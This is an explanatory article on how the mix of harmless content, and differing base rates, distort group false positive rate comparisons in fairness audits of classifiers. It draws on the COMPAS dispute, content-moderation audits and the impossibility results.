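# How harmless content distorts false positive rates in fairness audits of classifiers

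## False positive rates and how fairness audits use them

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as spam or not spam, hate speech or not, and likely or unlikely to reoffend. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Auditors often compare this rate across groups when people suspect that a classifier treats one group worse than another. If a social media platform wrongly removes 6% of one group's harmless posts and 2% of another's, it seems three times as strict with the first group. This comparison is simple and has respectable theory behind it, but because the rate is divided by the number of harmless posts a group writes, it depends on what those posts are like as well as on how the system treats them.

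### The table behind the rates

Take a platform with a single rule, against hate speech, and a classifier that removes posts. Each post either breaks the rule or does not, and the classifier either removes it or leaves it up. A post that does not break the rule is a benign post. Suppose that 1,000 posts arrive in a day and fall out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
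|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 70 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign posts | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the classifier flagged the post. All the basic measures are fractions of these counts, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | In the example |
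|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | benign posts removed | all benign posts | 45 of 900, 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | violating posts left up | all violating posts | 30 of 100, 30% |
| Precision | violating posts removed | all removed posts | 70 of 115, 61% |
| One minus precision | benign posts removed | all removed posts | 45 of 115, 39% |
| Base rate, or prevalence | violating posts | all posts | 100 of 1,000, 10% |

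The same 45 mistakes make up 5% of benign posts and 39% of removals. Only the first percentage counts the 855 benign posts that the system left up, so a system can have a low FPR even when a large share of its removals are wrong.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the platform acts on items that score at or above a chosen decision threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write this rule as *d(x) = 1* if and only if *s(x) ≥ t*, where *x* is all the information available to the system about an item, *s(x)* is the score, *t* is the threshold and *d(x) = 1* means that the platform acts. They distinguish the score from the true risk, which is the actual probability that an item with those features belongs to the target class, and warn that the two may be only weakly related.

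If the platform raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, some posts that used to come down now stay up, and no posts that used to stay up now come down. The FPR can therefore only fall or stay the same, while the FNR can only rise or stay the same. Any reported FPR is the rate at a particular threshold, and a gap in FPR between two groups at 0.5 may be wider or narrower at 0.8.

A score is calibrated if it equals the fraction of posts with that score that break the rule. For example, 70% of all posts that score 0.7 should break it. For fairness, a score should mean the same thing in each group. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's example, white and black loan applicants with an estimated 10% chance of default should default at similar rates.

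### From error rate to fairness test

Demographic parity tests for equal treatment by checking whether the platform removes the same share of each group's posts. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave two reasons to reject this standard. First, if groups differ in how often the target outcome occurs, even a flawless classifier fails the test. Second, a bad classifier can pass by choosing the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other, as long as the percentages match.

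Their alternative compares only cases that share the same true outcome. Write *Ŷ* for the decision, *Y* for the truth and *A* for the group. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if *Ŷ* and *A* are independent once *Y* is given, which for yes-or-no decisions and two groups means:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and for *y* = 1

The equation requires equal false positive rates when *y* = 0 and equal true positive rates when *y* = 1. Equal true positive rates also mean equal false negative rates, since each is one minus the other. A perfectly accurate classifier always meets both requirements.

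Hardt and his co-authors also offered a weaker version, equality of opportunity, which applies the condition only to people with the "advantaged" outcome. In their standard example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. The test does not require equal chances across groups for people who would default.

In content moderation, a "positive" classification is the bad outcome for the author, and the benign posts are the ones that deserve to stay up, so equality of opportunity becomes equal false positive rates. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) interprets it this way for a classifier that removes toxic comments, which should not be more likely to remove safe comments from one group than from another. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) applies the same interpretation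 to predictions of reoffending, where the test concerns people who did not reoffend.

The terminology is inconsistent, though. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) uses "predictive equality" for equal FPR and "equal opportunity" for equal false negative rates, and notes that the two together amount to equalized odds. Anyone reading "equal opportunity" in an audit has to check which error rate it refers to.

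Hardt and colleagues call these tests "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of decision, truth and group, not on the features of individual items. This makes the tests practical for outsiders, who can rarely see inside a commercial system, but it also means that all benign posts count alike.

### The COMPAS dispute

Comparisons of false positive rates became widely known in 2016 through a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some American courts use it when deciding whom to hold before trial. Race is not one of its inputs. ProPublica, an American news organisation, matched scores from Broward County, Florida, to later arrest records and described its methods in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The error analysis covered 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up. ProPublica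 counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| FPR | 805 of 1,795, 44.85% | 349 of 1,488, 23.45% |
| FNR | 532 of 1,901, 27.99% | 461 of 966, 47.72% |
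| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174, 62.97% | 505 of 854, 59.13% |
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696, 51.43% | 966 of 2,454, 39.36% |

The accusation rested on the two false positive rates, which later writers usually quote as 44.9% and 23.5%. Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. The false negative rates showed the opposite pattern, with white reoffenders much more likely than black reoffenders to have been rated low risk.

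ProPublica chose the cut at 5. COMPAS labels scores of 5 to 7 "medium" and only 8 to 10 "high", but ProPublica combined the two because, according to the developer's guide for practitioners, both draw more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. When ProPublica counted only the high band, the disparity grew, with black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating. ProPublica took its method from a 2006 study in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army examined a different risk score among 532 men in a work-release programme and found a similar disparity in the errors.

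The developer, then called Northpointe and now Equivant, replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong statistics. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that the data show no bias against black defendants when analyzed with the correct ones, and that the scales are equally accurate for both races. The precision row supports this reply. Among people COMPAS rated higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so a higher-risk label was, if anything, wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

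Three researchers outside the company, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, supported its position in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Their argument rested on calibration. In a passage quoted in Long (2020), *Fairness in machine learning*, they report that a given COMPAS score corresponds to roughly the same chance of reoffending, regardless of race.

In a separate analysis that followed defendants over time, ProPublica found that black defendants reoffended at higher rates than white defendants in every risk category. It also found that black defendants with high scores were 2.99 times as likely to reoffend as those with low scores, compared with 3.61 times for white defendants. ProPublica took this difference as evidence that the score performs differently by race. But black defendants' higher reoffending rates within each category are hard to reconcile with the idea that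 the score exaggerates their risk.

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly from the same eight counts. ProPublica divided the number of mistaken labels by the number of people with no new arrest, and Northpointe divided it by the number of people with the label. The difference in base rates, 51% and 39%, explains much of why their answers diverge. Whether the divergence is unfair is a moral question that cannot be settled from the counts.

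A later correction to the data shows how much a metric depends on its denominator. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had inflated the share of reoffenders in the two-year dataset to 45.1%, when the correct figure was 36.2%. The error distorted precision, which is calculated from both people who reoffended and people who did not. It barely changed the FPR, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, or the FNR, which is calculated only from those who did. An FPR is robust to mistakes about how many violators there are, but not to changes in the make-up of the harmless cases, because it is calculated only from those cases.

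### Why moderation audits use it

The FPR is an appealing measure in both courts and content moderation because a false positive falls on someone who did nothing wrong. In moderation, that person loses a post that followed the rules. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) describe the harm as a limit on people's opportunities to express themselves and take part in public discourse, and add that it is worse when it falls systematically on particular social groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* likewise offers the rule of thumb that fairness usually depends more on false positives when the flagged outcome is undesirable, as in firing or risk assessment, and more on false negatives when it is desirable, as in hiring or admissions.

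Moderation fits the rule only in part, because missed violations also harm people. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages. The simplest system, a keyword list, flagged 52.7% of the harmless test cases in English and none in Hindi written in Latin script. The list matched nothing in Hindi, so it also missed every implicitly hateful Hindi case. Judged on false positives alone, Hindi speakers would still rank as the best-treated group in the study. An equal or low FPR is therefore little evidence of fair treatment unless the FNR is also checked.

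Audits still report the FPR by group. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and based their group comparison on equalized odds. On one dataset, Google's service had an FPR as high as 99% for content about Jewish and disabled people. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran four large language models as hate speech detectors on HateCheck, a public suite of short test statements with known labels (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*). One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group.

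These two audits group posts by the people mentioned in them, while others, like the one in Google's example, group posts by author. The arithmetic is the same, but false positives on posts that mention a group make a topic harder to discuss, while false positives on posts by a group make it harder for its members to speak.

The 10.4% figure comes from 13 wrongly flagged statements, 8 of which contained reclaimed slurs, words that members of a group have taken over for their own friendly or defiant use. HateCheck includes such statements for only some groups, so the figure may overstate unequal treatment. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group named, the model's excess FPR for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own comparison, which assumes that the data for every group come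 from the same underlying distribution. If one group had many more edge cases, its error rates would be higher, and the auditor could no longer infer bias from them.

On a real platform, a group's FPR is calculated over the benign posts its members wrote, which aren't matched to those of other groups. Groups differ in how many benign posts they write and in what kind. Almost no system would flag a birthday greeting, but many would flag an angry quotation of an insult. A difference between two groups' rates, or a match, may therefore reflect what the groups posted as well as how the classifier treats comparable posts.

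## How obviously harmless posts lower a group's false positive rate

Obviously benign posts, such as birthday greetings, are far from anything the rule forbids. Borderline benign posts, such as angry quotations of an insult, are close enough that a classifier may flag them. If two groups' benign posts contain different shares of each kind, a classifier that treats the groups identically can still have very different false positive rates for them.

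### The two-group example

In this invented example, a classifier never flags obviously benign posts and flags 10% of borderline ones, no matter who wrote them. In one month, group A writes 1,000 borderline posts and 9,000 obviously benign ones. Group B also writes 1,000 borderline posts, but it writes 49,000 obviously benign ones because its members send far more greetings and thank-you notes. Each of the last two rows of the table changes one thing about group B.

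| | Borderline benign posts | Obvious benign posts | Wrongly flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 49,000 | 100 | 0.2% |
| Group B with A's mix | 5,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 1.0% |
| Group B with harsher treatment | 1,000 | 49,000 | 300 | 0.6% |

In the first two rows, the two groups have the same number of difficult posts, and the classifier makes the same number of mistakes on each group. Group A's FPR is still five times group B's, only because group B's denominator includes 40,000 more obviously harmless posts.

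The gap comes from the groups' different mixes of borderline and obviously harmless posts, not from group B's greater volume. In the third row, group B still writes five times as many posts as group A, but both groups write one borderline post for every nine obviously harmless ones. Group B's false positives rise to 500, and its FPR is 1.0%, the same as group A's.

The fourth row is more worrying for an auditor. The classifier flags 30% of group B's borderline posts and still only 10% of group A's, a threefold difference on the only posts it wrongly flags. Group B's FPR rises to 0.6%, still well below group A's, so an auditor who compared the two rates would conclude that the classifier disadvantages group A. The classifier would have to flag half of group B's borderline posts, 500 of 1,000, before the two rates matched.

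A significance test can show that a difference in false positive rates is unlikely to be chance, but not whether it comes from the classifier or from the posts. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a moderation system that processes several kinds of media together, highlights the largest difference in FPR between any two subgroups. It treats a raw gap as weak evidence, because with many small subgroups some pair will differ by luck. It therefore tests every pair with Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least that large, and corrects for the number of comparisons. The difference between groups A and B is real and would easily pass this check, since their rates are about 13 standard errors apart.

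### Share times flag rate

The general formula is short. Divide a group's benign posts into kinds, and for group *g* and kind *k* write *w*<sub>gk</sub> for the share of the group's benign posts that are of that kind and *f*<sub>gk</sub> for the fraction of them that the classifier flags. Then:

FPR<sub>g</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>gk</sub> × *f*<sub>gk</sub>

The shares add up to one, so the FPR is a weighted average of flag rates, with weights that depend on what the group posts. Group A's rate is 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 0% = 1.0%, and group B's is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.2%. If the classifier treats two groups alike, their flag rates *f* match for every kind of post. An auditor who has only the two FPRs cannot check whether the flag rates match, because many combinations of shares and flag rates give the same average.

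When no obviously harmless posts are flagged, a group's FPR is its borderline share times its borderline flag rate. The ratio of group A's FPR to group B's is therefore the ratio of their borderline shares times the ratio of their borderline flag rates. In the original example, this is 5 × 1 = 5. When group B is treated more harshly, it is 5 × ⅓, or about 1.7, so group A still has the higher FPR even though group B's borderline posts are flagged three times as often.

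Adding a post of any kind, not just a greeting, lowers a group's expected FPR whenever the classifier flags that kind less often than the group's current average. For example, adding posts with a flag rate of 0.5% would lower group A's FPR of 1.0% and raise group B's FPR of 0.2%.

Real classifiers do have very uneven flag rates. The HateCheck audit by Wang and Song included 173 statements that quote hate speech to challenge it. One model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of them (16%), and these errors were spread evenly across the groups the statements mention. On a platform that used this model, people who often quote and rebut abuse would tend to have a higher FPR than people who rarely do, even though the model is no stricter with one group's counter-speech than with another's.

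The same audit suggests that different classifiers tend to misclassify the same posts. All four models misclassified 26 statements, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Twenty-four of these were abuse of individuals or attacks on targets that HateCheck's definition of hate speech does not protect, such as "You are human garbage." Such statements are nasty but benign under a rule against hate speech. A group whose members often insult each other would therefore probably have a high FPR under any of the four models.

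Medical researchers call a similar pattern the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed in a high-risk population typically has higher specificity when doctors use it in a low-risk one. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears, or one minus the FPR. The people without the disease differ between the two settings. Those at a specialist clinic were usually referred because they had symptoms, while a screening programme tests many people who have none. Sensitivity, the share of true cases the test catches, typically falls in the low-risk population, so false negative rates also depend on the mix of cases.

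### Facebook's objection

In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) at Facebook gave this effect as one of their reasons for not using equal error rates as their default fairness measure. They discuss a hypothetical system that removes bullying and harassment. They say that most posts on a platform, such as "Happy birthday!", are obviously neither, and that no moderation system will ever remove such posts. Yet every one of these posts counts in the denominator of the FPR. The team calls it clearly undesirable for a group's tendency to share benign messages to affect a fairness assessment.

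The Facebook team applies the same objection to the people who label posts for the company. An auditor can compare these labellers' decisions with an expert's and calculate an FPR for each group of authors, just as for a classifier. But a birthday greeting is so easy to judge that getting it right is no evidence about whether the labeller is biased. A labeller who wrongly marked 10% of borderline posts as bullying, whoever wrote them, would seem five times as error-prone with group A's posts as with group B's. For both people and models, the team prefers to measure how strict the decisions are at the threshold.

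The paper came from employees of a company whose systems outsiders often judge by their error rates, so they had an interest in its conclusion. That doesn't matter much for the arithmetic, which anyone can check. A bigger problem is that the paper gives no figures for how much the mix of benign posts differs between real groups. It shows that the distortion can happen, but not how large it is on Facebook or anywhere else.

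### More arrests, lower false positive rate

Sam Corbett-Davies, who co-wrote the Facebook paper, and Goel had already made a parallel argument about criminal justice to rebut the idea that a group's FPR is a reasonable proxy for its well-being. They imagine that prosecutors start enforcing low-level drug laws, mostly against black people. The newly arrested people have a low risk of violent reoffending, so the courts release them before trial.

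Courts detain the same number of black defendants who would not have reoffended, but there are now more such defendants in total. Black defendants' false positive rate therefore falls, even though the only policy change arguably hurts black people.

In ProPublica's COMPAS data, 805 of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest had a higher-risk rating, a false positive rate of 44.9%. Suppose the police had arrested another 1,640 black residents for minor offences, COMPAS had rated them all low risk, and none had been arrested again. The false positive rate would have been 805 of 3,435, or 23.4%, the same as for white defendants, although those 805 people would still have had a higher-risk rating.

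Unlike Group B's members, who choose to write birthday greetings and lose nothing by it, the new defendants did not choose to enter the denominator, and they are harmed by becoming defendants. A falling FPR can therefore accompany either a harmless change or one that hurts the group.

Heavier policing can also raise a group's false positive rate. Many pretrial risk tools add up recorded markers such as prior arrests, pending charges and missed court dates. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models a tool that flags anyone with enough of these markers, and assumes two groups with the same rate of violence. If police watch one group more closely, its members accumulate more markers without being any more dangerous, so the tool can wrongly flag more of them. Suppose the tool flags anyone with at least two of three markers, and each marker appears independently. If people who will not become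 violent have a 20% chance of having each marker, the tool wrongly flags about 10% of them. If the chance is 40%, it wrongly flags about 35%.

In the formula, arresting new low-risk people changes the shares *w*, while adding to the records of people already in the system changes the flag rates *f*. One wave of minor arrests could lower the group's FPR this year by bringing in people with clean records, then raise it later if the same people came back to court with a prior arrest. The model in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* is deliberately simple and shows only the direction of the effect, so we cannot use it to determine which influence would be larger in a real county.

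### Flooding a platform with easy cases

Anyone who can change the mix of posts can deliberately change the rate. Bakalar and colleagues describe how this could work with false negatives. If a platform has committed to equal false negative rates, bad actors from one group can post large amounts of easily caught harassment. This lowers their group's false negative rate, so the platform has to become more lenient with the group's other posts to restore equality.

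Suppose two groups each post 1,000 subtle harassing messages, and the platform misses 300 from each, an FNR of 30%. Some members of one group then post 2,000 crude threats, and the platform removes every one. The group's FNR is now 300 of 3,000, or 10%. To bring it back to 30%, the platform would have to miss 900 of the group's violating posts. The crude threats score far above any threshold the platform would consider, so all 900 would have to be subtle ones, and the platform would miss 90% of the group's subtle harassment instead of 30%.

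The platform could instead restore equality by becoming stricter with the second group until its FNR also fell to 10%. The flooders would then gain no leniency, but the second group's members would lose more benign posts because of what the flooders did.

A commitment to equal FPRs can have a similar effect even when everyone acts in good faith. To raise group B's rate from 0.2% to 1.0%, the platform would have to flag 500 of group B's borderline posts instead of 100. To lower group A's rate to 0.2%, it could flag only 20 of group A's borderline posts. Either way, the platform would stop treating borderline posts equally, and it would flag group B's at a higher rate because group B's members send more greetings.

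Flooding remains a thought experiment, and Bakalar and colleagues report no case of it. It works only if a platform sets a separate threshold for each group and adjusts it to keep the rates equal, so the platform must know who belongs to which group. Bakalar and colleagues note that platforms may ask for age and gender but rarely collect or infer race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Accounts that post crude threats also tend to get suspended. Flooders would gain nothing if a platform published error rates without using them to set thresholds, although the published FNR would still make the platform seem better at catching that group's harassment than it is.

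### When the effect is small

Two groups' FPRs are a fair guide to how the classifier treats them if borderline posts make up similar shares of their benign posts, but these shares may be tiny. Suppose that 98% of one group's benign posts and 99% of another's are obviously harmless. Their borderline shares are then 2% and 1%, so if the classifier treats both groups equally, the first group's FPR is twice the second's. If the borderline shares were 10% and 9%, the same one-point difference would make the first group's FPR only about 11% higher. Because most posts on a large platform are obviously harmless, small differences in what people post can produce large ratios between FPRs.

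The effect also shrinks when the classifier makes mistakes on obvious posts. If it flagged 1% of them in the two-group example, group A would have 190 errors in 10,000 benign posts, or 1.9%, and group B would have 590 in 50,000, or 1.2%. Group A's rate would then be 1.6 times group B's, instead of five times. If the classifier flagged obvious and borderline posts equally often, the mix of the two would not affect a group's false positive rate.

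Some classifiers have flagged obviously harmless posts. Bakalar and colleagues mention that researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating comments, found that their toxicity classifier labelled innocuous comments as toxic because they contained words such as "gay" or "muslim". The researchers fixed this by adding more neutral phrases with those words to the training data. Before the fix, even a gay man's birthday greeting to his husband might have been removed, which would have been a plainer case of unfairness than any dispute over a borderline post. An auditor who left obvious posts out of the calculation would miss it.

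A difference in mix may explain only part of a gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) compares black and white defendants charged with misdemeanours, the least serious category of offence, across different numbers of prior offences. In both groups, defendants with more prior offences had higher FPRs, as one would expect if flag rates depend on the kind of case. But the FPRs of black and white defendants still differed considerably, even among those with few prior offences. Prior record and severity of charge therefore could not explain the whole racial gap, though defendants who match on both can still differ in other ways that affect their scores, such as age.

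## When differing base rates push false positive rates apart

Group B's extra greetings lower both its base rate and its FPR, because they add to its total posts without adding any violations. Statistics textbooks seem to rule out differing base rates as the reason FPRs differ, but an auditor who sees both numbers might still reach that conclusion.

The textbook view is that the FPR should not depend on the base rate. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, illustrate this with a prostate cancer test in 2,162 men who also had a biopsy. The test wrongly flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without significant cancer, an FPR of 84%. Monaghan and colleagues say this share should not change if 10 or 1,000 of the men had cancer instead of the actual 499, though they concede in parentheses that some features of studies and populations can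 make it vary. Corbett-Davies and Goel, by contrast, call the FPR "particularly sensitive" to the base rate.

Both claims are right because they concern different changes. Adding violating posts cannot change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from benign posts. But groups with different base rates usually write different benign posts too, and that can make their false positive rates differ.

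### Two ways for base rates to differ

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) separate these cases in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Here, *X* stands for the features of a post, *Y* for whether it breaks the rule, and *A* for its author's group.

- **Label shift:** the groups have different proportions of violating and benign posts, but violating posts look the same in both groups and so do benign posts. *P(Y)* differs between groups and *P(X | Y)* does not.
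- **Covariate shift:** the groups write different kinds of post, but a post with given features is equally likely to break the rule whoever wrote it. *P(X)* differs between groups and *P(Y | X)* does not.

In the invented example below, a classifier can distinguish only greetings, heated posts and posts that contain slurs. In group C, 0% of greetings, 20% of heated posts and 80% of posts with slurs break the rule. (Some posts with slurs are benign because they quote or reclaim the word.) The classifier uses these percentages as its scores and removes anything that scores at least 0.5, so it removes every post with a slur. The number of violating posts of each kind is in brackets.

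| | Greetings | Heated posts | Posts with slurs | Base rate | FPR | Precision | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 600 (0) | 300 (60) | 100 (80) | 14.0% | 20 of 860, 2.3% | 80% | 43% |
| Group D (label shift) | 600 (0) | 270 (30) | 60 (40) | 7.5% | 20 of 860, 2.3% | 67% | 43% |
| Group E (covariate shift) | 800 (0) | 150 (30) | 50 (40) | 7.0% | 10 of 930, 1.1% | 80% | 43% |

Group D writes the same benign posts as group C and half as many violating ones. Its FPR has to match group C's under any classifier that ignores the author's group, however inaccurate. Group E writes fewer heated posts and fewer slurs. Its base rate is close to group D's, but its FPR is less than half of group C's, even though the classifier's scores are exactly right for both C and E.

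Pfohl and colleagues show more generally that, under label shift, every group-blind classifier has equal FPRs across groups. Under covariate shift, even the best possible classifier, whose score for each post is the true probability of a violation given the post's features, generally has unequal FPRs, and collecting more data of the same kind does not close the gap.

Equal FPRs under label shift also depend on the classifier not using the author's group. In group C, 80% of posts with a slur break the rule, compared with 67% in group D. A classifier given the author's group could learn this difference, and with a threshold of 0.7 it would remove these posts in group C but leave them up in group D. The FPR would then be 2.3% for group C and zero for group D.

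### Which case fits moderation

Label shift is most plausible when the label causes the features. An infection causes symptoms and test results, and these may stay much the same among infected people even if more people in a town catch it. In moderation, the label depends on the features, because someone reads the post and decides whether it breaks the rule. If the rule applies to everyone alike, the same post should get the same verdict whoever wrote it, so covariate shift is the natural starting assumption.

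It can fail if the verdict depends on something the classifier doesn't see. A reclaimed slur may be benign when a member of the group it refers to uses it, but a violation when an outsider does. A moderator may also have read the whole thread while the classifier received one comment. The same text can then break the rule more often in one group than in the other. Pfohl and colleagues call this outcome shift if the groups' texts are otherwise alike. FPRs generally differ in this case too, even after matching posts on their text.

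An auditor can check for label shift by comparing the groups' benign posts. In the two-group example, 10% of group A's benign posts are borderline, compared with 2% of group B's, which rules out label shift. On a real platform, the auditor would need a labelled sample of benign posts from each group.

To test for covariate shift, the auditor can train one model on the posts alone and another on the posts plus the author's group. If the second predicts violations better, the group carries information that the post does not, and the covariate shift assumption does not hold. Pfohl and colleagues ran this comparison on American census survey data, with race and ethnicity as the groups. Adding the group improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but made less difference to predictions of who earned more than $50,000. Covariate shift therefore fit the income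 task better than the insurance task.

Finding no improvement is weaker evidence, because if the groups write in different languages or dialects, a model can infer the group from the text, and adding a group label doesn't help. Pfohl and colleagues show that when features separate the groups this well, the best group-blind model behaves as it would under covariate shift, whatever process produced the data.

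### Chouldechova's identity

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Alexandra Chouldechova set out the arithmetic that links groups' base rates to their error rates. The link holds whatever makes the groups differ.

Suppose a group writes *N* posts and a share *p* of them break the rule. The classifier catches a fraction 1 − FNR of the *pN* violating posts, so it makes (1 − FNR) × *pN* correct removals. For each correct removal, it makes (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* benign posts gives:

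FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the number of violating posts per benign post. To check the identity on the two-group example, suppose that groups A and B also write 400 violating posts each and the classifier catches 300 in each group. It wrongly removes 100 benign posts in each group, so precision is 75% and the FNR is 25% for both.

- Group A: 400/10,000 × 100/300 × 0.75 = 0.04 × 1/3 × 0.75 = 1.0%
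- Group B: 400/50,000 × 100/300 × 0.75 = 0.008 × 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.2%

Only the first factor differs, and it accounts for the whole fivefold gap. This does not show that a low base rate causes a low FPR. Suppose group B wrote 2,000 violating posts instead of 400 and the classifier caught 1,500. Group B would then have the same base rate as group A, but its FPR would still be 0.2% (0.04 × 1/15 × 0.75), and its precision would rise from 75% to 94%. This is the change Monaghan and colleagues have in mind. The identity holds in both cases, so an auditor cannot use it to predict which other terms will change when the base rate does.

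Holding precision and the false negative rate (FNR) fixed shows how much of a gap in false positive rates (FPRs) corresponds to the difference in base rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and FNR for black defendants as for white defendants, their base rates of 51% and 39% would have given FPRs of 38% and 23%. The actual FPR for black defendants was 45%, because COMPAS also gave a higher-risk rating to a larger share of black reoffenders than white reoffenders. Its slightly higher precision for black defendants offset part of that increase.

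### The impossibility results

If a classifier has the same precision for two groups with different base rates, the identity implies that their FPRs and FNRs cannot both be equal. The exception is a classifier that makes no false positives, because its FPR is zero for both groups.

If COMPAS had had the same 59% precision and 23% FPR for black defendants as for white defendants, it would have had to miss 68% of black reoffenders while missing 48% of white ones. Chouldechova found that COMPAS's precision was about equal for the two groups when the cut-off for "higher risk" was a score of 5 or more, but that both error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs, so choosing a different cut-off would not have settled the dispute.

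Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, extended the conflict from yes-or-no decisions to the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration:** scores match actual frequencies within each group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** benign cases have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** violating cases have the same average score in both groups.

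They prove that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The reason takes only a little algebra. Let *a* be the average score of benign posts and *b* the average score of violating posts. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so *p* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*, which rearranges to:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *a*/(1 − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is also the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, which makes the right-hand side undefined. Every benign post then scores 0 and every violating post scores 1.

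Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, examine a different pair of standards, demographic parity (equal shares of positive decisions) and equalized odds. When base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both only by deciding at random. In their invented example, a bank preselects mortgage applicants from two age groups. In one group 33% would repay on time, and in the other 10% would. The bank satisfies both standards if, in each group, it selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, but a lottery would do just as well. They advise checking whether base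 rates differ before relying on demographic parity.

Kleinberg and colleagues present their theorem as an unavoidable trade-off between reasonable ideas of fairness, without recommending any of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel, because of infra-marginality, regard the theorems mainly as proof that several flawed criteria conflict. On this view, a decision-maker could reject equal error rates without losing anything that matters.

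### Risk distributions and infra-marginality

A group's risk distribution shows how the true risks of its posts, meaning their actual probabilities of breaking the rule, are spread between 0 and 1. The average of this distribution is the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates always have different risk distributions, whatever features the system uses. The features affect the distribution's shape, since risks bunch around the average when the features are uninformative and mostly move towards 0 or 1 when they are informative.

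Once a platform sets a threshold, the distribution of risk determines the FPR. Among posts with risk *r*, a fraction 1 − *r* are benign. The FPR is the number of benign posts above the threshold divided by the total number of benign posts.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that legal and economic ideas of fairness mostly concern the margin, the cases right at the threshold. If a platform removes posts from one group at a 50% risk and posts from another only at 70%, it holds them to different standards. The FPR does not measure this difference in standards directly. Its numerator includes benign posts with a risk of 95%, which either standard would remove, and its denominator includes greetings with a risk of almost zero. Groups C and E face the same threshold of 0.5, but their FPRs are 2.3% and 1.1%.

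To see how much the shape of the risk distribution affects error rates, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated them for a family of simulated distributions. They varied the base rate and the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen violating case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. At a fixed threshold, precision and the FPR both rose with the base rate, and the FPR rose especially steeply. A high FPR may therefore mean that a group faces a lower threshold or that it has a higher base rate. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a test that estimates the threshold itself.

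Hardt and colleagues argued for their fairness test on the grounds that a higher FPR for one group shows that the system has worse information about that group, so pressure to equalise the rates would lead developers to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined this argument with the Broward County data. They fitted their own model of arrests for violent offences, using the COMPAS scores among other features, and supposed that a court detains everyone with a risk of at least 25%. Black defendants had a much higher FPR than white defendants, but the model ranked defendants within each group about equally well, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75.

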